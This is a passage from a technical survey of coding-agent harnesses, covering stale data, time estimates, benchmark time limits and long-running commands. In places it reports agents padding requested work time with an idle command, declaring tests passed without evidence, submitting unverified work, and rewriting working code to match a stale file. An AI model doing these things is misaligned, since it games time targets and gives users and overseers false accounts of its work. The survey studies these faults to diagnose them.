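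The agents had usually seen the contradiction. Claude Code pointed it out in 79 of 80 runs, but 86.2% of its choices in those runs still followed the file. Codex CLI mentioned it in only 2 of 80 replies. In 20 runs, Codex CLI rewrote the existing code to match the file, and the project's original tests then failed in 17 of those runs.

Xu and Wu's explanation is that developers train models to rank instructions above tool output, so that a malicious web page cannot redirect an agent. The harness presents the instruction file as an instruction, while the code arrives as the output of a file-reading tool. A line like "use `print` for messages" therefore outranks the code it once described.

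Their remedy is to add one sentence to the user's own instruction file, telling the agent to "follow the conventions used in the existing code" when the documentation and the code disagree, and to list each inconsistency in its final reply. With this sentence added, 91.4% of choices followed the code, no agent rewrote existing modules, and all tests passed. The result also supports the explanation, since the stale file did not change. But the file was the outdated source in every project. If a team writes down a new convention before converting its old code, the same sentence would presumably make agents keep following the old one, so such a team should say in the file that a migration is under way.

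An agent's own experience can go stale in the same way. In *Experience Rot*, Xu, Yin and colleagues (2026) had agents complete a task with a tool, changed one detail of the tool without announcing it, and then gave them a similar task. In one case, a calendar service renamed its field `attendees` to `guests`. The agent could see the new definition but still wrote `attendees`. The service accepted the call and stored a meeting without participants.

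When the meaning of a number had changed, such as whether priority 1 is the highest or the lowest, and the documentation did not explain it, agents with no experience succeeded in 63% of tasks and agents with outdated experience in 23%. Even where the tool definition listed the new field or values, experienced agents succeeded only 49% of the time. They searched the documentation before their first write in at most 6% of runs. Reading the stored result back after writing did help, but it more than doubled the number of model calls. The six models were mostly small or fast versions, and the services were designed to hide the errors. A service that rejected unknown fields would have exposed the renamed field immediately.

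### The gap between check and action

A correct check can also go out of date before the agent acts on it, which programmers call a time-of-check to time-of-use problem. This can happen while the model reasons, but the delay is usually much longer when the agent waits for a person's approval.

Lyu, Ren and colleagues (2026), in *From Version Conflicts to Decision Conflicts*, use the example of an agent that proposes a refund of 80 pounds, within its limit of 100, and waits for approval. Several things can change in the meantime:

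| Change before the refund | Right response |
|---|---|
| The customer's display name changes | Update the name and proceed |
| The limit falls to 90 | Proceed |
| The product turns out not to be defective | Reconsider the refund |
| The limit falls to 50 | Block |
| Another worker issues the refund | Block |

A simple version check, which compares a record's current version number with the one the agent saw, treats all five alike. Lyu and colleagues' system stores the conditions that justify the refund and rechecks those that a change affects. It gave the intended response in all 210,000 test executions, but these repeated 15 hand-written cases and didn't use a language model. The results show that the program follows its rules, but the tests didn't examine whether an agent could work out the right conditions itself.

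Checking an observation again just before a write shortens the gap between check and write but does not close it. In *Stale Does Not Mean Unsafe*, Zheng, Long and colleagues (2026) forced changes into that gap on a PostgreSQL database. Checking and then writing produced unsafe writes in 45.5% of trials, the same rate as writing without a check. The figure does not measure how often this happens in normal use, where a change would seldom land in those few milliseconds.

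A conditional write leaves no gap between the check and the change, because the database does both in a single step. For instance, `UPDATE snapshots SET promoted = true WHERE id = 7 AND validation = 'passed'` does nothing if validation has failed in the meantime. Web services offer the same protection through the `If-Match` header. Similarly, a Git server refuses an ordinary `git push` if the shared branch has commits that the agent's copy lacks.

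The condition can name a version number or the facts that matter. In the scripted PostgreSQL trials, neither check allowed an unsafe write under the conditions the designers had declared. The version check blocked 80% of harmless changes, while the check on facts blocked none. But the check on facts needs a complete list, and it missed all five hazards that the designers had left off the list. A version check is therefore the safer default when nobody can say exactly which facts matter, though it causes some needless retries.

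The harness should supply the version number from its own record of the read. When Zheng and colleagues used the number the model wrote in its request, 4.9% of decisions led to an unsafe write. In 43.7% of its proposals, Phi-4-mini gave a different number from the one it had seen, and sometimes that number happened to match the new version.

A conditional write can check only data that the target system can read. If the refund limit is in another database, the write can succeed after the limit has dropped, because the order record is unchanged. The same problem arises in the pull request example if the reviewer's approval is stored separately from the server that performs the deployment. Some tools don't offer conditional writes, and the alternatives are less effective. *The Balkanization of Execution-Security Research for AI Coding Agents* (2026) reports that combining rewritten prompts,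 monitoring and merged tool calls lowered the rate of such flaws from 12% to 8% in the 66 tasks of *Mind the Gap* (2025).

Reading the result back after a write is still worthwhile. However, some services keep several copies of their data, and an immediate read may reach a copy that does not yet include the write. *Verified Tool Calls Improve LLM Agent Reliability Under Non-Atomic Failures* (2026) points out that the agent may then conclude that the write failed and repeat it. If the write does not appear, the agent should wait briefly and read again before retrying.

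### Expiry dates and corrections

Some tool results have a stated expiry time. *ContractBench* (2026) covers temporary download links and access tokens, which are valid from issue, $t_{\text{issue}}$, until just before $t_{\text{issue}} + \tau$. A harness can read that limit and enforce it in code.

For other facts, the agent can include an expiry time when it writes a note. Under the assumptions in the first table, a note about the test server might read: "Version 4f2c91, read from the status page at 16:45. Check again after 16:52, and before any deployment." The source matters as much as the time, because the agent needs to know where to look. Notes that an agent will use to resume work after several days need both the source and the time.

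An expiry date doesn't help when a fact changes before that date. *STALE* (Chao, Bai and colleagues, 2026) presents 400 scenarios in which later information invalidates a memory without directly contradicting it. For example, a note may name a reviewer, and a later message may mention that she has moved to another team.

Where the harness can detect a change, it can correct the old observation in the agent's history. Liu and colleagues compared this with a simple alert on 40 question-answering tasks, in which a file changed just after the agent had read it. Without help, Claude Sonnet 5, GLM 5.2 and DeepSeek V4 Pro each answered between 15 and 24 of the 40 questions correctly. With an alert that the file had changed, they each answered between 23 and 31 correctly. In GLM's runs, the alert helped mainly when the agent then reread the file, with 17 of 18 such answers correct, against 6 of 22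 otherwise.

The paper's own system, Concord, replaces the old text if the change is small. If the change is large, Concord removes the old text and requires a new reading. With Concord, all three models answered all 40 questions correctly. The test conditions were favourable because every change went through a tool that Concord monitors, and it would have missed edits made any other way. Changing an earlier message also invalidates the prompt cache from that point on, which the paper's token counts don't reflect. Concord does not correct summaries or plans that the agent has already based on the old text, so a plan to deploy the wrong version can remain after the version number in the history is corrected.

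## Estimating durations and working to a deadline

Suppose the team needs the bug fix on the test server by 17:00 for a demonstration. The agent opens its pull request at 16:00, and CI fails at 16:30. A corrected version needs another CI run of 8 to 40 minutes and then a deployment, so it might miss the deadline. The agent has to predict how long the remaining work will take, know how much of the hour has passed, and act on that knowledge, for example by asking for a later demonstration. A model can be good at one of these and poor at another.

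### Predicting how long a task will take

In *Can LLMs Perceive Time?*, Garikaparthi (2026) asked four models how long they would need for each of 68 short tasks, such as writing a function or summarising a text, and then timed them. GPT-5's median estimate was 6.1 times too long and GPT-4o's was 3.6 times too long. The paper's headline range of four to seven times covers only these two models. Two small open models, OLMo3-7B and Qwen3-8B, underestimated more often than not, and their estimates had no significant correlation with the real durations.

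A model with no sense of scale might still identify the longer of two tasks. To test this, Garikaparthi chose 26 pairs of tasks that simple rules of thumb would get wrong. In 11 "counter-intuitive" pairs, the task with the harder label finished sooner. GPT-5 chose correctly in only 2 of these 11, which suggests that it judged duration by difficulty. The evidence is thin, because guessing would give a score this low about 3% of the time and the other three models scored close to 50%. In four of the pairs, the two average durations were also less than 8% apart.

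The paper also reports that estimates were off by a factor of 5 to 10 when models worked with tools. Most of GPT-5's results on the six tasks, which took it about a minute each, fit this range, although one estimate was 26 times too long. Four of GPT-4o's six runs lasted between 609 and 616 seconds. These runs seem to have hit a ten-minute limit, in which case they are weak evidence of how well it estimates durations.

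Newer agents do better on longer work. *AgentTime* (Ofengenden and Andriushchenko, 2026) used 222 tasks from 18 benchmarks, from exam questions to research projects that can take many hours. Agents forecast how long a task would take them in one session and did it in another, with no time limit. Claude Fable 5.1, GPT-5.6 Sol and GPT-6 Astra all gave a median forecast of 15 minutes, and their median runtimes were 13, 6 and 10 minutes. Individual forecasts were typically wrong by a factor of 2.6 for Fable, 3.8 for Sol and 2.9 for Astra, and most were too long.

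### Whether models repeat human durations

The usual explanation for these overestimates is that training text often includes how long a job takes a person but rarely how long it takes a model. A model's speed also depends on its hardware and on how busy the servers are, and the prompt normally has no information about either.

Some of the evidence fits this. When Garikaparthi raised GPT-5's reasoning effort from minimal to high, the median overestimate fell from 7.8 to 3.8 times, probably because the runs became longer and so came closer to human durations. In a preliminary *AgentTime* study, Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5 both tended to predict about an hour and a half for rebuilding a program from scratch. Opus took 85 minutes on average, so it looked well calibrated, but GPT-5.5 took 17.5 minutes, so its predictions were much too long.

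But the models don't simply repeat a human figure. In another preliminary study, Fable 5 estimated about four times longer for a skilled professional than for itself, and Sol about three times longer. Ofengenden and Andriushchenko also fitted the line

$$\log \hat{T} = \alpha + \beta \log T$$

where $\hat{T}$ is the forecast and $T$ the actual runtime. If a model gave the same guess for every task, $\beta$ would be 0, and if its forecasts grew in proportion to runtime, $\beta$ would be 1. Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5 had values of 0.24 and 0.19 on the program-rebuilding tasks. On the 222 varied tasks, the three newer agents had values between 0.89 and 1.12. It is easier to tell an exam question from a research project than one programming job from another, so part of the improvement may come from the choice of tasks. Perhaps the models start from a human duration and shorten it by too little, but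 neither paper tests this directly.

Measured durations are a better basis for scheduling than any of these estimates. Garikaparthi recommends logging how long each type of task takes and looking up past times in the log. In the example, the harness could report how many recent CI runs finished within 25 minutes, which is about as long as the agent can wait if the deployment takes five.

### Sensing how much time has passed

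Without a clock, a model can still estimate elapsed time from the amount of text. Wang, Bai and colleagues (2025), in *Discrete Minds in a Continuous World*, express this as

$$T_{\text{wall}} = T_{\text{tok}} \times V$$

where $T_{\text{tok}}$ is a number of tokens and $V$ the seconds that each one takes. This works reasonably well for text that the model generates at a steady speed. It fails for incoming text, because a user can paste a long document in a second or spend an hour on one sentence. The length of a tool result is no better guide.

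To see whether models make this connection, Wang and colleagues showed six open models 300 pairs of chatbot responses and asked which response in each pair had taken longer to generate. The models chose correctly in 67% to 92% of cases, and in 93% to 100% when the prompt included token counts. The researchers then added timestamps that showed the longer response finishing faster, as might happen on a quicker machine. When the prompt included both token counts and these timestamps, the two smallest models followed the timestamps in 13% and 16% of cases, the two models with over 70 billion parameters in 40% and 49%, and two models trained to reason before answering in 94% and 99%.

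Recent agents seem to judge elapsed time mostly from such written cues. Ofengenden and Andriushchenko asked their three agents how long 23 finished tasks had taken. With the history intact, Sol's estimates were typically off by only 7%. When the researchers removed timestamps and other time cues, Sol's typical error rose to a factor of 5.4, and Fable's and Astra's rose to about 2.6. They also removed the models' hidden reasoning, which might have helped the models judge how long a run took. Still, the result is another reason to put timestamps on tool results.

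### Changing course when time is short

Models respond slightly to plain statements of urgency. Wang and colleagues added sentences such as "I'm in a big hurry right now" to 2,017 questions. Responses became 11% shorter on average for the easiest set and 5.5% shorter for the hardest, and accuracy mostly stayed the same or rose. The models may have taken "quick" to mean "brief", which requires no sense of time.

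In the same paper's BombRush game, a model searches a grid for a bomb, and its reasoning uses up time on a countdown (500 tokens might use five seconds). The model sees the remaining time before each move. Llama-3.3-70B and QwQ-32B wrote less per move as time ran out, while Qwen-2.5-72B wrote little from the start and hardly changed.

A deadline given only once has much less effect than a repeated countdown. *Real-Time Deadlines Reveal Fragile Temporal Adaptation in LLM Strategic Dialogues* (Sehgal, Guntuku and Ungar, 2026) had pairs of agents negotiate a job offer in 240, 300 or 360 seconds. Each message used up time as if spoken at 150 words per minute. The agents were told this rate, so they could have worked out the remaining time from the length of the conversation. GPT-5.1-chat-latest closed 4% of deals when given only the initial deadline and 32% when every message came with a countdown.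 It closed at least 98% when the limit was a number of messages instead of seconds, so it was able to reach agreements.

In a later round of tests, some agents had to estimate the elapsed and remaining time themselves before each action. The table gives the percentage of deals closed.

| What the agents had | GPT-4.1 | GPT-5.1-chat-latest | GPT-5-mini |
|---|---|---|---|
| Initial deadline only | 43.3 | 1.7 | 16.3 |
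| Instruction to track the time themselves | 55.7 | 35.7 | 14.3 |
| Countdown | 70.3 | 23.7 | 35.3 |

For GPT-5.1-chat-latest, even the countdown was less effective than the words "Deadline approaching-act with urgency" on every message. This warning contains no information about the time, so part of the model's difficulty was turning a number of seconds into a decision. But the warning also appeared at the start, when there was no hurry, and rushing from the first minute would make an agent perform worse on some tasks.

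The countdown produced a statistically significant gain in only five of ten model configurations. Some models closed almost no deals under any condition, so their results are uninformative. Reasoning could also use up the available time. With reasoning switched on, Qwen3-8B produced about 2,500 reasoning tokens per message and closed no deals, compared with 31% when reasoning was switched off.

For the 17:00 deadline, a harness could show the agent the remaining time and its consequence, for example "25 minutes left; only a third of CI runs finish that fast". This fits Su and colleagues' finding that, for the missed medical check-up, stating that the appointment had passed worked better than giving the date alone.

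### Working for a set time

Users also ask agents to work for a fixed time, such as spending an hour making a program faster. In the main *AgentTime* experiment, each prompt ended by asking the agent to work "for a full" number of minutes or hours. Each task had up to three versions, and the longest requested time was typically 16 times the shortest.

| Agent | Runs within 5% of the request | Typical error factor | Increase in runtime for a request 16 times longer |
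|---|---|---|---|
| Fable 5.1 in Claude Code | 4% | 2.9 | 1.9 times |
| GPT-5.6 Sol in Codex | 39% | 1.8 | 5.0 times |
| GPT-6 Astra in Codex | 63% | 1.2 | 12.1 times |

Fable mostly took as long as the task needed, regardless of the requested time. It also tended to think before checking a clock. On one chemistry question with a requested time of 75 seconds, it reasoned for ten minutes before checking the time, and answered after fifteen minutes.

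When Ofengenden and Andriushchenko swapped the harnesses of Fable and Astra on 34 tasks, the difference between the models largely remained. Slow inference doesn't explain it either, because Fable stopped early in 89% of the runs with the longest requests. That leaves training as the most likely cause.

An agent can also meet a time target without working the whole time. In 14 of 158 Astra runs with usable transcripts, the agent appeared to finish and then ran a command that did nothing until the time was up. In another 74, it went back over earlier work, which may or may not have been useful. For nearly two thirds of tasks, each agent scored the same with the longest requested time as with the shortest. Scores rose for about a quarter. In one computer-use task, Fable scored 36% when asked to work for 15 minutes and 100% when asked to work for an hour.

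These results come from one prompt wording at maximum reasoning effort, with one run per task and duration. They also don't measure how well an agent meets a deadline, because "work for an hour" asks it to continue after the job is done, while "finish within an hour" lets it stop. The second wording suits a user who wants the result as soon as it is ready.

### Training for a time budget

The reward in training has to make the same distinction. *Engagement Process* (2026) uses a budget $B$ of 1,000, 2,000, 4,000 or 8,000 tokens, which the prompt states in words. The reward is

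$$R = \begin{cases} 1 & \text{if the answer is correct and uses at most } B \text{ tokens} \\ 0 & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

A comparison model trains under the same 8,000-token limit, but its reward depends only on correctness, which isolates the effect of the budget. An early answer gets the same reward as one that uses the whole budget, so the model has no reason to use up the remaining tokens. But a token budget does not include time spent waiting for tools.

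*Timely Machine* (2026) includes that time. Its total for a task with $N$ steps is

$$t_{\text{all}} = \sum_{i=1}^{N} \left(t_{\text{gen}}^{(i)} + t_{\text{tool}}^{(i)}\right)$$

where $t_{\text{gen}}$ is the time spent generating text and $t_{\text{tool}}$ the time spent on tool calls. According to Ofengenden and Andriushchenko, it sets budgets of seconds and rewards models for using all of them. Such a reward could teach a model to pad its work unless the extra time also has to improve the result. They suspect that Astra's accuracy comes from duration instructions in its reinforcement learning, but they had no way to check.

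### How a time limit changes a test score

Most benchmarks and training sandboxes stop an attempt after a fixed time, often without telling the agent. An attempt that would otherwise succeed then passes only if

$$\frac{N}{v} + kD \leq L$$

Here $N$ is the number of tokens the agent generates, $v$ its speed in tokens per second, $D$ the time its tools need on an idle machine, $k$ the slowdown from other work on that machine, and $L$ the limit.

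An attempt that uses 40,000 tokens and 300 seconds of tool time takes 800 seconds at 80 tokens per second, which is about Fable's speed in *AgentTime*. It passes under a limit of 900 seconds. If the servers are busy and the speed drops to 60 tokens per second, the same attempt takes 967 seconds and fails. It also fails at full speed if other jobs make the tools take 50% longer, because the total is then 950 seconds. The agent wrote the same code each time. In training, the reward would wrongly penalize the slower attempts, and the model would learn from a failure that it did not cause.

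The best measurements of this kind of distortion concern memory and processors, not time limits. Anthropic's *Quantifying infrastructure noise in agentic coding evals* (2026) compares one Claude model's scores on Terminal-Bench 2.0, a set of command-line tasks for agents, under six resource settings. These ranged from strict enforcement of each task's recommended resources to no cap, with the same harness and tasks throughout. The score was 6 percentage points higher with no cap than with strict enforcement.

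Giving the agent up to three times the recommended resources mainly prevented crashes and did not significantly change the score. Beyond that, the score rose by almost 4 points, while infrastructure errors fell by only 1.6. The agent could now succeed with heavier methods, such as installing a large set of data science packages where a leaner program would also have worked. A longer time limit would presumably first let unlucky runs finish, and then allow slower methods. Anthropic mentions time limits only in passing, but reports anecdotally that pass rates vary with the time of day, probably because the API's response times do.

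*AgentTime* includes a small direct comparison of two routes for sending requests to a model. Astra answered 12 of 20 exam questions on time when Codex used its normal connection, and 7 of 20 when the requests went through OpenRouter, a service that forwards them to model providers. With so few runs, the difference could be chance. Still, when the target was 75 seconds, an answer counted as on time only up to 78.75 seconds, so even a small delay could make it late.

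Terminal-Bench's limits have needed correction. Snorkel AI's *Terminal-Bench 2.1* reports that version 2.1 fixed 28 of 89 tasks, some of which had resource budgets too tight for valid solutions to finish. Version 4.0 adopted an eight-hour limit for every task, after runs with ample time and resources. This limit is tighter for some models than for others. Frontier models now rarely or never reach it, but Claude Sonnet 5 sometimes does. Sonnet 5 used 21.6 billion tokens on the full test, compared with 6.5 billion for Claude Opus 5.

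Small effects are hard to detect from single runs. For *On Randomness in Agentic Evals*, Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus collected 60,000 attempts on SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark of real software bugs. They found that single-run scores varied by 2.2 to 6.0 percentage points depending on which run they picked, so a two-point drop in a single-run score after a time limit is shortened could easily be noise.

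### Setting and reporting a limit

The following procedure adapts Anthropic's method for memory and processors to time.

1. Decide what the limit is for. If the task has a real deadline, such as the 17:00 demonstration, tell the agent and measure total time, because slow inference would matter in use as well. If the limit only stops runs that have hung, keep it well above normal durations. To leave serving speed out of the score, limit tokens and tool time separately.
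2. Run every task several times with a very long limit that the agent doesn't know about. Include the slowest model in the comparison. Record whether each run passes, its total time $t_i$, and how much of that time went to tools.
3. Use these runs to estimate the score under any shorter limit:

$$S(L) = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \mathbb{1}\left[\text{run } i \text{ passes and } t_i \leq L\right]$$

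The bracket counts as 1 when both conditions hold and as 0 otherwise. If 80 of 100 runs pass, 70 of them within half an hour and 79 within two hours, a half-hour limit lowers the score by ten points and a two-hour limit lowers it by one. For a safety limit, choose a value that lowers the score by less than the variation between repeated runs. The estimate is slightly too low if the benchmark also scores unfinished work, and it doesn't apply if the agent will know the limit, because it may work differently.
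4. Repeat a sample of tasks at the chosen limit on a busier machine and at another time of day. If the score falls by more than the usual variation, raise the limit or reserve the hardware.
5. Count timeouts separately from wrong answers for each model. Read a few of the transcripts to see whether the agent was making progress or stuck.
6. Publish the limit, whether the agent knew it, and whether the time included API delays and retries. Also publish the model provider, the guaranteed and maximum memory and processor share, the number of parallel runs, and the number of repeats. After any change to the limit, run all the models again, as Terminal-Bench's versioning rules require.

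## Running builds, tests and other long commands

Harnesses also limit how long they wait for a single command. Most commands finish quickly, so the limit rarely affects them, but a few long ones take up most of the total time. *Ask the Tool, Don't Guess* (Liu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) examined about three thousand recorded runs of mini-SWE-agent, a small open-source harness, on bugs from SWE-bench. Fewer than 3% of the tool calls accounted for almost two thirds of the time spent in tools. These were mainly package installs, builds, test suites and scripts the agent had written.

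One of the long calls was a build of scikit-learn, a machine-learning library. The agent ran `python setup.py build_ext --inplace`, which compiled 66 files and took 232 seconds when the researchers replayed it. The agent had piped the output through `tail`, which prints only the last few lines, and only after the build ends. For nearly four minutes, there was no output to show whether the build was working or stuck.

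### Why durations are hard to predict

A harness could set a sensible time limit for each command if it knew roughly how long the command would take. To test this, Liu and colleagues replayed the recorded commands in an idle sandbox, where they finished about ten times faster than in the original runs. Restricting the sandbox's share of the processor had almost no effect, but running other jobs on the same machine made most commands several times slower. Even the ranking of the long commands changed, as their durations in the original runs did not correlate with their durations on the idle machine.

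A timeout of twice the idle duration would have killed many of these commands in the original runs. Logging past durations, as Garikaparthi advises, helps only if the log comes from a similarly busy machine. Near the end of a command, predictions from a mixture of conditions were about ten times worse than predictions from matching ones. Most logs are also too short. Continuum, a published predictor, needs about a hundred past calls of a tool before it relies on them, and only a handful of tools in the data reached that number. Logs would probably be more useful for a CI service that runs the same pipeline many times a day on similar machines.

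Operators can export the duration of every Codex tool call, according to OpenAI's *Advanced Configuration*. The metric includes the name of the internal tool, such as `shell`, but not the command, so operators have to check the transcripts to see whether the longest calls were builds or tests.

### From a timeout to a background process

The simplest way to run a command is a blocking call with a hard timeout. The harness starts the command, waits for it to finish, and kills it if it exceeds the limit. With a limit of 120 seconds, the harness would kill the scikit-learn build after about 34 of its 66 files. If it kills the whole pipeline, `tail` terminates before printing anything, and the agent gets no output. An agent that starts with a 60-second limit, doubles it after each failure, and restarts the build from scratch each time would spend 60 + 120 + 232 = 412 seconds on a 232-second build.

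A harness can make a hard timeout less wasteful by returning whatever the command printed before it was stopped. Simple Strands Agent, the harness in *Dissecting Model Behavior Through Agent Trajectories* (Gupta, Chaturvedi and colleagues, 2026), does this when it can. It also returns every command's status and exit code (by convention, 0 means success), and it shortens long output by cutting the middle, because test results usually come at the end.

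A soft timeout leaves the command running when the limit passes. The harness returns the output so far and an identifier, which the agent can use to wait again, read new output or stop the process. Codex works roughly like this. Its default command tool, except on Windows, runs each command in a terminal session, according to OpenAI's *Configuration Reference*. To wait for a command still running, the model sends empty input to that session. Each wait can last up to five minutes by default, as OpenAI's *Sample Configuration* shows.

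The length of each wait determines how often the harness has to call the model just to continue waiting, which costs money each time. Tan, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *BOXBOX*, describe agents that changed this setting themselves. BOXBOX lets an agent pause its task, review its own history and rewrite the code of its harness. In one task, an agent was speeding up Clippy, a program that checks Rust code. Its command tool waited only as long as the model had requested, so it often returned before a build had finished. The agent changed the rule to

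$$\text{wait} = \min\big(\text{hard limit},\ \max(\text{requested wait},\ 180\text{ s})\big)$$

The tool still returns as soon as the command finishes. If the command is still running after 180 seconds, the tool returns a snapshot of its progress. The scikit-learn build would need two calls under this rule. An agent optimising a music synthesiser made a similar change, and a single call then completed a build, five test renders and the checks on their output.

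Agents with BOXBOX made their programs 1.70 times faster within four hours, compared with 1.44 times for agents with a fixed harness, and their average model cost fell from $23.22 to $16.43 per run. These figures reflect all the changes the agents made, including new benchmarking tools and shorter histories. Tan and colleagues did not measure the effect of the longer wait separately.

If the agent expects a command to be long, it can start it in the background from the outset. On Linux, the following works in any harness that has a shell and lets background processes survive the call:

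```
rm -f test.exit
setsid bash -c 'echo $$ > test.pid
  make test > test.log 2>&1
  echo $? > test.exit' < /dev/null > /dev/null 2>&1 &
```

The call returns immediately. The process writes its ID to `test.pid`, its complete output to `test.log` and, at the end, its exit code to `test.exit`. The redirections on the last line matter because some harnesses wait as long as any process holds the call's output open. Deleting the old `test.exit` first prevents the agent from mistaking a previous run's result for the current one.

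The agent doesn't always know in advance that a command will be long. *Sema Code* (Wang, Zhou et al., 2026) describes a harness that moves such commands to the background automatically. When a command exceeds its limit, the harness hands the whole shell session, including its open output files, to a background manager and gives the agent a fresh shell so that the old command doesn't block the next one. The manager saves the output in memory and on disk. When the command ends, the manager adds a notice to the agent's history that prompts the model to examine the result. *Sema Code* gives no measurements, so it is unclear how much time the automatic handover saves.

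Stopping a background command takes some care. A build starts compilers, and a test runner starts worker processes. Killing only the first process can leave the others running, where they slow down the next attempt or hold on to a network port. The `setsid` command above puts everything in a new process group, and the agent can then stop the whole group:

```
kill -TERM -- -"$(cat test.pid)"
```

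The minus sign before the number sends the signal to the whole process group instead of a single process. `TERM` lets the programs delete temporary files and release locks before they exit. If any are still running after about ten seconds, the same command with `KILL` ends them immediately. A process that has started its own group receives neither signal, so if every process must be stopped, the harness should run the command in a container and stop the container.

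### How existing harnesses differ

The table compares what several harnesses do when a command runs longer than the wait. Two rows need background. Codex can also use tools through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a standard for connecting agents to outside services. Antigravity is Google's coding environment, and its row comes from *Bug*, a user's bug report on Google's developer forum.

| Harness | When the wait ends | How the agent gets the result |
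|---|---|---|
| Codex, command tool | Command keeps running in its terminal | Waits again, up to 5 minutes at a time |
| Codex, MCP tools | Call times out after 60 seconds by default | Depends on the service |
| Simple Strands Agent | Harness interrupts the command | Partial output, where available |
| BOXBOX, after the agent's change | Tool returns a snapshot after 180 seconds | Waits again |
| Sema Code | Harness moves the command to the background | Completion notice |
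| Antigravity | Command goes to the background after a wait set in the call | Asks for the status by ID |

If the agent in the pull request example starts CI through an MCP tool that returns only when CI has finished, even the shortest run, at 8 minutes, exceeds Codex's default 60-second limit on MCP tools. CI may well continue on the other machines after Codex has stopped waiting, and an agent that treats the timeout as a failure could start a second run, which would be worse for a deployment. It is safer for the tool to start the job, return an identifier at once and offer a separate call for the status. Alternatively, the operator can raise the limit with `tool_timeout_sec`.

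### Faults and how to recognise them

Most faults with long commands leave a recognisable pattern in the transcript:

| Fault | Pattern in the transcript | Remedy |
|---|---|---|
| The harness kills a healthy build | A timeout after output that was still advancing, or after no output because of `tail` | Use a soft timeout or the background |
| The agent restarts the build from zero | The same command with a longer limit, and the same first lines of output | Look for a surviving process and finished files first |
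| A development server never returns | A line saying that the server is listening, then nothing until the timeout | Start it in the background and request a page |
| A filter hides the output | `tail`, `-q` or a redirection, often with exit code 0 | Save the full output and the command's own exit code |
| The status stays on "running" | Repeated status checks with no new output | Check the process itself |
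| The agent declares success too early | A claim that the tests passed, with no test summary or exit code before it | Require the exit code |

Few studies count these faults. Gupta and colleagues collected about 154,000 agent trajectories and used a language model to classify the tool calls and the cause of each error. Their categories separate commands that never started from programs that crashed, but there is no category for a command that was running normally when a timeout killed it.

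The evidence on hidden output is better. In 100 runs that Liu and colleagues did themselves with Qwen 3.8 Flash, commands that hid output with `tail`, a quiet flag or a redirection to a file accounted for five out of every six seconds of tool time. Agents have a good reason to hide output, since a long build log would fill their history with text of little use. The habit varies between models, and the researchers found no link with model strength.

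A filter can also hide a failure. In the Bash shell, the exit code of a pipeline is normally that of its last command, so `make test | tail -5` returns 0 if `tail` succeeds, even if the tests failed. When Liu and colleagues removed such filters from the agent's commands, the number of non-zero exit codes rose from 298 to 753 over the same 100 tasks. They don't break down the increase, but much of it probably consists of failures that `tail` had hidden. The command `set -o pipefail` makes Bash return a failure if any command in the pipeline fails.

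A non-zero exit code does not always indicate a problem. `grep` returns 1 when it finds no match, and a test runner returns a non-zero code when it works properly and finds a failing test. Gupta and colleagues found that the raw error count was substantially higher than the number of real tool failures. The harness should therefore give the agent the exit code and the end of the output, rather than just "success" or "error".

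Unlike a build or a test run, a development server is supposed to run indefinitely. One agent in the recorded runs ran Django's test server with a 12-second `timeout`. This is long enough to see whether the server starts, and the call returns at a predictable time. But the agent can't test the website in its next call, because the server has stopped by then.

In the Antigravity bug report, the user describes commands that had visibly finished in the terminal while the status tool still returned "RUNNING" and no output. The agent kept checking for five to ten minutes or more, until the user cancelled it and pasted in the output. This happened several times in a normal session, and the harness listed some finished commands as having run for over six hours. The report is undated and comes from one user, who could not find what triggered the fault, so it is weak evidence of how common such faults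 are.

The files from the background example give the agent a second way to check whether the tests have finished. If `test.exit` exists, they have finished, whatever the status tool returns. If it doesn't exist but `kill -0 "$(cat test.pid)"` succeeds, the process still exists (`-0` checks for it without sending a signal). If neither the file nor the process exists, something killed the tests before they finished, for instance because the machine ran out of memory, so the agent has no result and should not report one.

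A harness can also lose track of a command when the shell itself dies. This happened to Tan and colleagues during a long Clippy build, and the harness stopped with an error. The repaired version opens a new shell but does not repeat the interrupted command, because it may already have changed files. The agent has to inspect the state of the project before deciding whether to run the command again. The same rule suits a deployment whose connection breaks halfway, because repeating the command could deploy twice.

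Agents claim success too early for several reasons. An agent may read a partial log in which every test so far has passed, or mistake the message that a background job has started for a sign that it has finished. In the pull request example, an exit code of 0 from the deployment command shows only that the server accepted the request, so the agent still has to read the version number from the test server. Some models submit work without checking it. When Liu and colleagues gave four models the same tasks, one of the two closed frontier models usually submitted its work after a handful of steps and rarely verified it.

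### Reading progress from a running command

Many of these faults would be easier to avoid if the harness knew how far a command had got. For the scikit-learn build, Liu and colleagues obtained this in two steps. Their harness first did a dry run, which lists the work without performing it and gave the total of 66 files. It then switched on the compiler's verbose output, which names each file as the compiler starts on it. If $k$ of $N$ files are finished after $t$ seconds, and files take about equally long, the remaining time is

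$$\hat{r} = t \cdot \frac{N - k}{k}$$

At a steady pace, the build finishes its fortieth file after about 141 seconds, so the formula gives 141 × 26/40, or about 92 seconds remaining. This estimate needs no history from other machines. If the machine slows down, the estimate adjusts as soon as the files start to take longer.

Other commands need other methods:

- **Progress bars.** mini-SWE-agent turns off the bars of common Python tools. The research harness turns them back on and removes them again from the text that the agent receives.
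- **Filtered output.** The harness copies the full stream to a separate file before it reaches `tail`. It can't do this for a `grep` or `sort` in the middle of a pipeline, and some of the longest test runs have one.
- **Test suites.** The test runner pytest prints a dot for each finished test. The harness counts the dots and gets the total from a run that only lists the tests.
- **Isolated builds.** Where a verbose flag can't reach the compiler, the harness counts the compiled files as they appear on disk.
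- **Scripts by the agent.** The harness asks the model to include a progress line when it writes a loop, and sends those lines to the separate channel.

A tool could also send progress messages directly. MCP defines a notification for this, but the researchers found no such mechanism in use in any call they sampled.

They then estimated how much tool time these methods could cover. A strong signal gives the fraction of the work that remains, while a weak signal shows only that the end is near, as when a build starts linking its compiled files into a program. The table gives percentages of tool time in three sets of runs, including some from OpenHands, an open-source platform for coding agents.

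| Type of call | mini-SWE-agent | OpenHands | Researchers' own runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strong signal | 38.2 | 50.6 | 48.0 |
| Weak signal | 28.0 | 8.6 | 23.8 |
| Too short to matter | 15.5 | 29.1 | 6.2 |
| Duration stated in the command, such as `sleep 420` | 0.4 | 0.0 | 10.1 |
| No readable signal | 18.0 | 11.7 | 11.9 |

These are upper estimates, because the researchers judged each call afterwards with full knowledge of it. In live runs, the harness delivered a strong signal for 20% of tool time. That rose to 33% when the researchers also prompted the model to add progress lines to its scripts, which increased the model's output by about a tenth. Neither version significantly changed how many tasks the agent solved.

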